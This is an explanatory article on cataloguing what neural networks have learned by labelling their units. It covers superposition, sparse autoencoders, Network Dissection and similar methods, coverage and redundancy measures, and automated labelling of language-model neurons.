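# Summarising what a neural network knows by cataloguing the concepts of its components

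## What a catalogue of a network's concepts is

A concept catalogue lists a neural network's internal components and gives each one a short label for the inputs that make it respond, such as "dog", "striped texture" or "immune signalling". Researchers compile these catalogues to get an overview of what a trained network has learned. Because networks have thousands to millions of components, programs do nearly all of the labelling. People then read a condensed version that combines near-duplicates into one entry and groups related labels. How far they can trust this version depends mostly on how many components repeat the same concept and how much of the network has no usable label.

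### Layers, activations and units

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number that comes out is one neuron's activation on that input. A layer of *d* neurons produces *d* numbers for every input, which together define a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues call this activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

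Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a new set of activations for each one. Many image networks use convolutional channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. This difference matters little for labelling. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) treats neuron, unit and filter alike as the smallest entity that can represent a concept. Here, "unit" means any single component that someone can label, whether a neuron, a channel or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (explained below).

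### Why list everything

Suppose someone suspects that a network for reading chest X-rays can identify which hospital took an image. To check, they record one layer's activations on X-rays from two hospitals and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital from those activations alone. This test doesn't require a catalogue, but it does require a suspicion to start from and labelled examples.

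Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", from tasks where it is the output, such as "What predicts which headlines people click on?" A researcher may be familiar with the concept of surprise without having guessed that it predicts clicks. *Position* grants that simpler methods may do better when the concept is known beforehand. A catalogue is for tasks where the concept is not known in advance, such as an audit that looks for whatever biases a model's decisions.

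A list can also lead people to claim that something is absent from the model because it isn't listed, which a single probe would not do. The less complete the list is, the less reliable that claim is.

### Why single neurons make awkward entries

The simplest catalogue would give every neuron one label, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The label "cat face" would be wrong for much of what activates it, and "cat face or car front" is hard to group with other labels.

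The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. The drawback is interference, in which activity along one direction registers faintly along others.

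Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours in two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced 120 degrees apart. Each coordinate represents more than one colour, so both "neurons" are polysemantic. The dot product of a point with red's direction (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) measures how much red the point contains. Pure red gives 1. Pure green gives −1/2, which is interference, and a ReLU removes it by setting it to zero.

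A point can be ambiguous when all three colours occur at once. A salmon made of 1 part red, 2/3 green and 2/3 blue lands on the point (1/3, 0), and so does a dark red made of 1/3 red and nothing else, so the point alone can't distinguish them. If at most two colours ever occur together, each point has only one reading. Superposition is workable when few concepts are present in any one input, a condition called sparsity. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare concepts as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

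Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against conflating the two. In one of its examples, a network multiplies two numbers using neurons that respond to their sum and difference, since *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. A researcher who varies *x* and *y* separately will find a neuron that fires when either is large, and may call it polysemantic, although the network has two dimensions for its two quantities and so doesn't need superposition. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because our vocabulary is limited. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs. On that definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form one concept, and "polysemantic"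 only means that people have no single word for it.

### Units from a sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions that no neuron matches, a catalogue needs units that do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that supplies them. Researchers leave the original model unchanged, record a layer's activity on a large body of inputs, and train the SAE to rewrite each record as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is a feature, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary.

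In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here *x* is the layer's activity on one input, a list of *D* numbers. The index *i* runs from 1 to *F*, the number of features, which is usually much larger than *D*. The vector $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}$ holds the encoder weights of feature *i*, and the constant $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ shifts the point at which the feature comes on. The decoder then rebuilds the activity:

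$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

The vector $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$ is the direction of feature *i* in activation space, $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i} \rVert_2\right]$$

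$\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over inputs. The first term is the squared distance between the activity and its reconstruction. The second term penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, $\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i} \rVert_2$, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors huge, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

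Suppose an SAE has three features, with the colour arrows as their encoder and decoder vectors and all constants set to zero. At the ambiguous point (1/3, 0), the encoder gives 1/3 for red and −1/6 for green and blue, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then returns exactly (1/3, 0), with a sparsity penalty of λ/3. The salmon reading would reconstruct the point equally well, but its penalty would be 7λ/3. The SAE therefore represents the point as dark red, the reading with the smaller penalty, which is correct if inputs are sparse but wrong if the picture was salmon.

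The sparsity penalty also weakens features that should be active. Some designs therefore drop it and keep only the *k* largest activations for each input, a method called TopK. Neither design's loss measures whether features are meaningful, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats good reconstruction and the recovery of an intended set of concepts as separate achievements. Some features never activate. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it stays inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

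### From model to overview

Projects differ in detail, but the work mostly runs through the same steps.

1. Choose the units. This means picking a layer, or several, and deciding between its own neurons or channels and the features of an SAE.
2. Collect the inputs that excite them. A probe dataset goes through the model, and for each unit the researcher keeps the inputs with the highest activations, plus some with low ones for contrast. A unit that responds to surgical scars will look blank on a dataset of holiday photographs.
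3. Label each unit. One way is to match its inputs against a fixed list of concepts, as the method Network Dissection does for image networks. Another is to show a language model the strongly and weakly activating texts and ask what the strong ones share.
4. Merge units whose labels or behaviour are nearly the same.
5. Arrange what remains into topics, a tree or a map that a person can take in.
6. Check the labels on inputs that played no part in writing them.

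Researchers can label a feature by its effects as well as by the inputs that activate it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes doing this by pushing the model's activity along the feature's decoder direction and seeing what happens. The two approaches can produce different labels, because what activates a unit and what the unit then does are different facts about it. Bricken and colleagues ask for both a description of when each feature is active and an account of its downstream effects that is consistent with that description. They also ask that the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does, which labelling individual features more carefully cannot achieve.

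Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as a hypothesis to be checked. A few selected examples that fit the label are weak support for it. Correct predictions on unseen inputs are stronger support, and correct predictions on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble examples of the concept but lack it, are stronger still. For a unit labelled "dog", pictures of wolves and foxes would be reasonable hard negatives to start with.

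### Coverage and redundancy

Suppose the labelling step gives a layer's six units the labels dog, dog, dog, wheel, grass and none, where "none" means that no label fitted. Someone has also listed the concepts they would like to find: dog, wheel, grass, cat and water.

Unit coverage is the share of units that receive a usable label, here 5/6. Concept coverage is the share of listed concepts for which at least one unit is found, here 3/5, because cat and water have none. The first measure goes from units to concepts and the second from concepts to units, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the two directions need not agree. In their illustration, three neurons cover "tiger", but one of them also covers cars. A search for tiger neurons finds that neuron, while a description of it has to mention both tigers and cars.

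Both fractions depend on choices that can't be seen from the percentage alone. If the six units are the live features of an SAE that also has four dead ones, unit coverage is 5/6 or 5/10, depending on whether the dead ones count. Adding poodle, terrier and spaniel to the list lowers concept coverage to 3/8 if no unit singles out a breed, though the network hasn't changed. Both fractions also depend heavily on what counts as "finding" a concept. Zhang and colleagues say that a unit detects a concept if it is active on nearly all of the concept's inputs, and separates it if it is also inactive on everything else. Under their definition of detection, a unit that is active on every picture detects both cats and water.

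Activity coverage asks how much of the layer's activity the catalogued units reproduce. The usual yardstick is variance, that is, how much the activity varies from input to input:

$$\text{activity coverage} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{cat}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

In this formula $\bar{x}$ is the average activity and $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is a reconstruction from the labelled units only. Suppose the six units are neurons, the five labelled ones have a variance of 1 each, and the unlabelled one has a variance of 5. The reconstruction holds the unlabelled neuron at its average, so it misses 5 of the total variance of 10. Activity coverage is therefore 50%, while unit coverage is 83%. With an SAE, the full dictionary already reconstructs the layer imperfectly, and leaving out the unlabelled features loses more activity.

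Redundancy is the extent to which several units carry the same or nearly the same concept. In the toy layer, five labelled units yield only three distinct concepts because three of the units are labelled "dog". Those three might be interchangeable, or they might respond to snouts, dogs on leads and dogs seen from behind, in which case the label is too coarse and merging the units loses these differences. The repetition may also come from feature splitting, in which one broad feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Wording can also hide redundancy, as when one unit is labelled "dog" and another that responds to the same thing is labelled "canine".

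### Three senses of "the model knows X"

A catalogue entry for "dog" naturally leads people to say that the model knows about dogs. This can mean that a unit responds to dogs, that the network's activity contains information about dogs somewhere, or that the model uses that information to produce its output.

A catalogue records what each unit responds to, so it can miss information that is spread over many units and that no single unit tracks. No unit in the toy layer is labelled "cat", but a probe that reads all six activations might still pick out cats, for example as the inputs on which the first dog unit is weakly active and the other two are inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that an inactive SAE feature does not necessarily mean the information is absent.

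The claim that a network uses a concept is stronger than the claim that the concept can be decoded from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from neuroscience between the information that an observer could decode from a system and the part that later stages of the system do decode. Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter note, its success may reflect a correlation that plays no part in the model's computation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concludes that a full analysis has to cover both what information is present and what is used.

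Some philosophers define representation partly by use. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. Two of them are that the model uses the information to perform its task and that the part could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that error be possible, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a model represents much less general.

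Researchers test whether a model uses a unit by intervening on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching the unit off and observing the output. Redundancy complicates this test too. If one of the three dog units is switched off, the other two may be enough to keep the output the same, even if the model was using all three. When the output does change, Hu and colleagues would still distinguish showing that the unit matters from explaining what it does.

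## Matching units to a fixed list of concepts and counting them

People used to label units by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly and writing down what they saw. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human labeller with a fixed list of concepts and a set of images in which annotators had already marked where each concept appears. A program compares every unit with every concept, keeps the best match for each unit, and counts how many different concepts were matched. Most of the work described here dates from 2017 to 2024 and concerns image networks that are small by today's standards. It still matters because the same questions about what a count means apply to newer catalogues.

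### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues combined five existing image collections into a dataset called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). It has 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations label individual pixels, although scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The team merged synonyms and dropped concepts with fewer than 10 sample images. The number of images per concept still varies widely, with an average of 491 for an object and only 38 for a scene.

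The program turns a convolutional unit's activation maps into a label as follows.

1. It finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images. This becomes the unit's own threshold.
2. It enlarges each map to the size of the annotations, filling in the values between the original points by interpolation. Maps from late layers are much coarser than the image.
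3. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
4. It measures how well the mask overlaps with the annotated pixels of each concept.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit *k* on image *x*, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels annotated with concept *c*, and the bars count pixels. The sums include only images that have some label of the same kind as *c*, because many images lack labels of certain kinds, such as texture. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the one with the highest IoU.

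Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels and a unit's mask covers 500 of them. Dogs cover 2,000 pixels, of which 200 lie inside the mask. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 200 = 2,300 pixels, so the IoU is 200/2,300, or about 0.087. The unit therefore counts as a dog detector, even though 300 of its 500 mask pixels show something else and it misses 90% of the dog pixels. Suppose cats cover 1,000 pixels, with 100 inside the mask. Their IoU is 100/1,400, or about 0.071, which also passes the threshold, but the catalogue lists the unit as "dog" because dogs have the higher IoU.

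Real scores are often not much higher. On Bau and colleagues' project page, the best dog unit in ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, has an IoU of 0.216, and the best house unit has 0.142.

### Detectors and distinct concepts

Network Dissection summarises a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. The total number of detectors is larger because it counts every unit that passes the cut-off. In the same ResNet-152, units 1573 and 1718 both detect dogs, and units 1410 and 301 both detect houses, so these four detectors count as two unique detectors.

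Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, prefer to count distinct concepts because this better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. But this count hides redundancy, since a concept with forty detectors counts the same as a concept with one. A concept with many detectors also doesn't necessarily have good ones. Among the object concepts in ResNet-152, the number of detectors had almost no correlation with their average IoU (r = 0.08).

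Layer size affects comparisons too. ResNet has the most distinct concepts of the architectures that Zhou and colleagues tested, but VGG, another image classifier, comes first when they divide the count by the number of units in the layer.

### What the counts showed

Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. One version was trained on the Places dataset to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Human raters described its units from the image patches that activated them most, and other raters checked the descriptions. The table shows the units whose descriptions passed, sorted by type. The last column gives the share of these units for which raters also accepted the Network Dissection label.

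| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
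| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

Early layers mostly respond to colours and textures. By conv5, more than half of the describable units respond to objects, although the network was trained only on scene labels. Raters also accepted the automatic labels most often in conv5, for 71% of its 194 describable units. That is about 138 units, only a little over half of the layer's 256. The test was fairly lenient, because raters saw only the patches with the highest activations.

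Earlier work had found random combinations of units just as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating conv5's activation space. If unit *a* responds to dogs and unit *b* to wheels, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, each of which mixes dogs with wheels. This loses no information, since the next layer can reverse the rotation and recover *a* and *b* exactly. But a random rotation of all 256 dimensions reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above and got almost the same accuracy with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

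So single units match nameable concepts more often than random directions do. A sparse autoencoder may still find better directions to catalogue, because it searches for good ones instead of taking them at random. The experiment also shows that a low count doesn't necessarily mean a layer has less information, since the rotated layer has exactly the same information as the original but a list of concepts only a fifth as long.

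Training can also affect which concepts a network's units detect. Three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts. Training without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread during training, considerably reduced the number of distinct concepts, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, much as they had done by hand, but they didn't test this directly.

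The training task also affects which concepts the units detect. A network that learned to colourise black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Retraining a network can also make its labels out of date. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and retrained it on Places. Only 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept, and one changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

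A wider layer has more units to label, so it may yield more concepts. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, they found more detectors and more distinct concepts, and accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. They had also removed the fully connected layers after conv5, so width may not explain the whole gain. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. A third possibility is that the extra units respond to things that aren't in Broden.

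### Labelling without pixel annotations

Adding a concept to Broden takes a lot of work because annotators must outline it in many images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by the group behind Network Dissection, updated the method by replacing human annotations with a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects. This limited the list to concepts that the model could outline.

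Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled probe images altogether. They used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar numerical representations. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each probe image. The program then records how strongly a unit responds to each image and looks for the word whose scores best match those responses. A basic version of the comparison is

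$$\mathrm{sim}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that most strongly activate unit *k*, $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability that word *t* fits all of them, and $p(t)$ estimates how well it fits the top images of units in general. The second term penalises words that would suit almost any unit, and λ sets how heavily. The version that Oikarinen and Weng settled on uses the top 100 images and gives the highest-ranked ones slightly more influence.

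The accuracy of the matching depends heavily on the comparison used. Each output unit of an image classifier stands for one class, so its meaning is known. On the output units of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, the final version of the comparison picked the right class name 95% of the time, against 16% for plain cosine similarity.

Changing the list of concepts in CLIP-Dissect only requires editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. But CLIP-Dissect gives every unit the word that scores highest, so unit coverage is automatically 100%. To make the figure informative, they added a cut-off, chosen so that labels above it would average at least 0.75 on a human rating from 0 to 1. By this standard, 77.8% of the units they examined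 in ResNet-50 were interpretable, and 69.7% in a smaller network trained on Places. A stricter target would have lowered both figures.

CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that the probe images don't show. With probe images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Network Dissection could not have done this, because the IoU of an absent concept is zero. The drawback is that CLIP's own associations also affect the labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" when the unit probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when the better label was probably "blue".

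*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) still uses human labels but needs them only for whole images. Its method, INVERT, compares every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't, and computes the share of these pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more strongly. This share, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Unlike Network Dissection, INVERT also tests whether the difference in activations could be due to chance.

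INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, and Network Dissection for about 19%. This comparison disadvantages Network Dissection, which had to compare masks made from rectangular boxes with units that give one number per image. On two networks that outline objects, where masks suit the task, the methods were much closer, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one network and 95.2% for both methods on the other.

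INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which makes distinct concepts harder to count. A unit labelled "dog OR llama" and another labelled "dog OR wolf" would count as two concepts, although they may overlap almost entirely. The labels also depend on how broad the user wants them to be. When the label had to cover only a small share of the images, the best three-part label for one unit in ResNet-18 was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When it had to cover at least 1% of the images, the best label became "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", with an AUC of 0.82. *CoSy* (2024) notes that INVERT needs more computation than CLIP-Dissect.

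### A list of two million concepts

Concept Induction uses the longest list of concepts. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) draws labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, the method collects the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to at most 20%. A logical reasoning program then searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the strongly activating images and not the others. The program relies on human annotations of which objects are in each image, but not where they are. Few of the two million classes can therefore match an annotated object directly, but the program can also use broader classes above those objects in the hierarchy.

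Dalal and colleagues then test each label on new pictures from an image search. They call a label confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found by searching for it activate the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures (89%) activated neuron 1, compared with 29% of pictures found with other labels.

Concept Induction, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 each supplied labels for the same layer of 64 neurons, in a network trained to tell ten kinds of scene apart. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, proposed its labels from lists of the objects in the images. Concept Induction gave 20 neurons a confirmed label, with 19 distinct labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled 8 neurons with 5 distinct labels, and GPT-4 labelled 27 with 14. GPT-4 therefore has the highest unit coverage, and Concept Induction has the most distinct labels.

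Part of Concept Induction's lead comes from counting overlapping labels separately. Its 19 labels include both "skyscraper" and "edifice, skyscraper", and both "road" and "road, car". GPT-4's 14 include "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene", as well as "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior". Merging these labels would lower both counts.

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never responded to any image, so Concept Induction's unit coverage is 31% of all neurons or 40% of the active ones.

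Some neurons received three different confirmed labels. The brackets in the table show what share of the pictures found with the label activated the neuron, then what share of other pictures did.

| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night table (90%, 57%) | dresser (95%, 66%) | Bedroom (98%, 63%) |
| 18 | slope (92%, 70%) | dining (93%, 74%) | Outdoor Scenery (92%, 74%) |
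| 43 | central reservation (96%, 85%) | highways (100%, 62%) | Outdoor Urban Scene (91%, 58%) |

The labels for neuron 3 could all describe bedrooms, and those for neuron 43 roads, but "Dining" and "Outdoor Scenery" can hardly both be right for neuron 18. Both were confirmed because the neuron responds to most pictures of any kind, and the rule for confirming a label doesn't account for how often other pictures activate the neuron.

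### How often a labelled unit responds to something else

A separate statistical test catches some of these cases. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), an earlier paper on Concept Induction, 81% of building pictures activated the neuron labelled "building", but so did 73% of other pictures. The difference in activation was not statistically significant.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured how often neurons activate on pictures that lack the concept they are labelled with. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), was active to some degree on 85% of pictures without one. It exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 58% of them, 40% on 20%, and 60% on 3%. Strong activations are much better evidence for a label than weak ones.

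Combining neurons also reduces false detections. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", was active on 55% of pictures without a skyscraper. Requiring four skyscraper neurons to be active together cut this to 13%, although the share of real skyscrapers detected fell from 99% to 81%. Listing one name per neuron, or merging these neurons into one entry, would not show that the group is more reliable than any one of its members.

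The paper calls these percentages error margins, but they don't measure how often a label is wrong when its neuron activates. That also depends on how common the concept is. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. The paper concludes that when the neuron reaches this level, "buffet" is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. But suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. At most 84 of those would activate the neuron to this level, since only 83.6% of buffet pictures activate it at all. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 would do so too, so the label would be wrong at least 93% of the time.

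The percentages also depend on which images are used. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on photographs from ADE20K, the dataset the original labels came from, with extra annotations from paid raters. For most of the 33 labels, false activations were less common in these photographs than in the web images, but for "buffet" they were about twice as common, at 25.8%.

### The list, the thresholds and the probe images

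Methods that choose from a list give a unit no label or the wrong one if the right concept isn't on the list. Bykov and colleagues showed this with neuron 154 of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. INVERT first labelled it "African chameleon". When the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and a matching label to the probe dataset, the neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron also feeds strongly into the network's output for "carton", so the model was using watermarks as evidence of cardboard boxes. Nothing in the original catalogue indicated this; the researchers looked for it because earlier work had reported the problem.

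In Network Dissection, the thresholds also limit which concepts can have a detector. In the earlier example, the mask covers 500 of 100,000 pixels. If a concept such as "sky" covers 20,000 pixels, its IoU can't exceed 500/20,000, or 0.025, even if the whole mask lies within the sky. A concept that covers only 10 pixels can't exceed 10/500, or 0.02. Neither could pass the 0.04 cut-off, however well the unit tracked it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

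The choice of probe images can matter even more. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports running Network Dissection on the same network with two image collections, ADE20K and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly with either collection, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 passed the 0.04 cut-off for both of their labels, which suggests that few of the differences arose from polysemantic neurons responding to a different concept in each collection.

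### Which scores researchers trust now

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scores themselves, and gives the example of a unit that responds only to pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three. If the score is the share of active images that fit the label, "animal" scores as high as "pet". "Dog" also ties with "pet" if the score is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. IoU is highest for "pet", at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

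They turned this idea into two tests, which make a correct label too narrow or too broad and check whether its score falls. Of 18 scores, only five passed both: IoU, F1 (a close relative of IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, a variant of AUC that is more sensitive to false alarms when a concept is rare. AUC failed because it can barely change when the label for a rare concept is made too narrow. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images show dogs and a unit ranks all 100 above everything else, the label "dog" has an AUC of 1. Removing the label from half of the dogs lowers the AUC only to about 0.997, because the 50 unlabelled dogs are a small share of the 9,950 images without the label. The IoU, computed on the unit's top 100 images, falls from 1 to 0.5.

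Network Dissection's scoring method has therefore held up better than its list of concepts. Researchers now often have a language model write free-text labels instead for language models and sparse autoencoders, while SemanticLens places units in a shared space that people can search by meaning. Fixed lists remain useful when the relevant concepts are known in advance. Dalal and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a list needs terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) that a general English vocabulary is unlikely to include.

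## Writing a description for every unit of a language model

Fixed lists work fairly well for image networks, where annotators can agree on what a picture shows. A unit in a language model may respond to legal disclaimers, to the middle of a web address or to words that introduce a contrast, and nobody has a list with all of these. Researchers therefore have a second language model write each label as free text. That model can describe almost anything fluently, so researchers also need a way to tell good labels from bad ones.

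### The explain-and-score loop

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run a large body of text through the model under study and save passages in which each unit is active, along with its activation on every token.
2. Show some of these passages to another language model, the explainer, and ask what the active tokens have in common. Its answer is the label.
3. Give the label to a scorer, which is also a language model, together with new passages but not their activations. Ask it to predict where the unit is active.
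4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version, called simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here *t* runs over the tokens, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages. Suppose a unit has the label "references to films", and its activations on the five words "They watched a movie trailer" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4. The scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 56/√(51.2 × 80), or 0.875. Predicting 10 instead of 8 for "movie" does not lower the score, because correlation ignores the overall scale. The score is below 1 because the scorer predicted 0 for "trailer", where the activation was 4.

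The first large use of this loop was *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its own label and then revised it.

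*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each labelled neuron in GPT-2 XL was active on all and only the texts that referred to the concept in its label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

A poor label can score well partly because of how test passages are chosen. Researchers usually mix the passages that activate a unit most strongly with random ones, because random passages rarely activate it. This favours labels that fit only the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported much lower scores with random passages alone, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives it tested.

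### Cheaper ways to score a label

Simulation is expensive, since the scorer has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler questions. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so they argue that a label should mainly predict whether the feature is active, and not how strongly. They tried four ways of testing this:

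- **Detection** gives the scorer whole passages and asks which ones activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** highlights some tokens in each passage and asks whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Embedding** uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, then checks whether the activating passages lie closer to the label.
- **Surprisal** checks whether knowing the label makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

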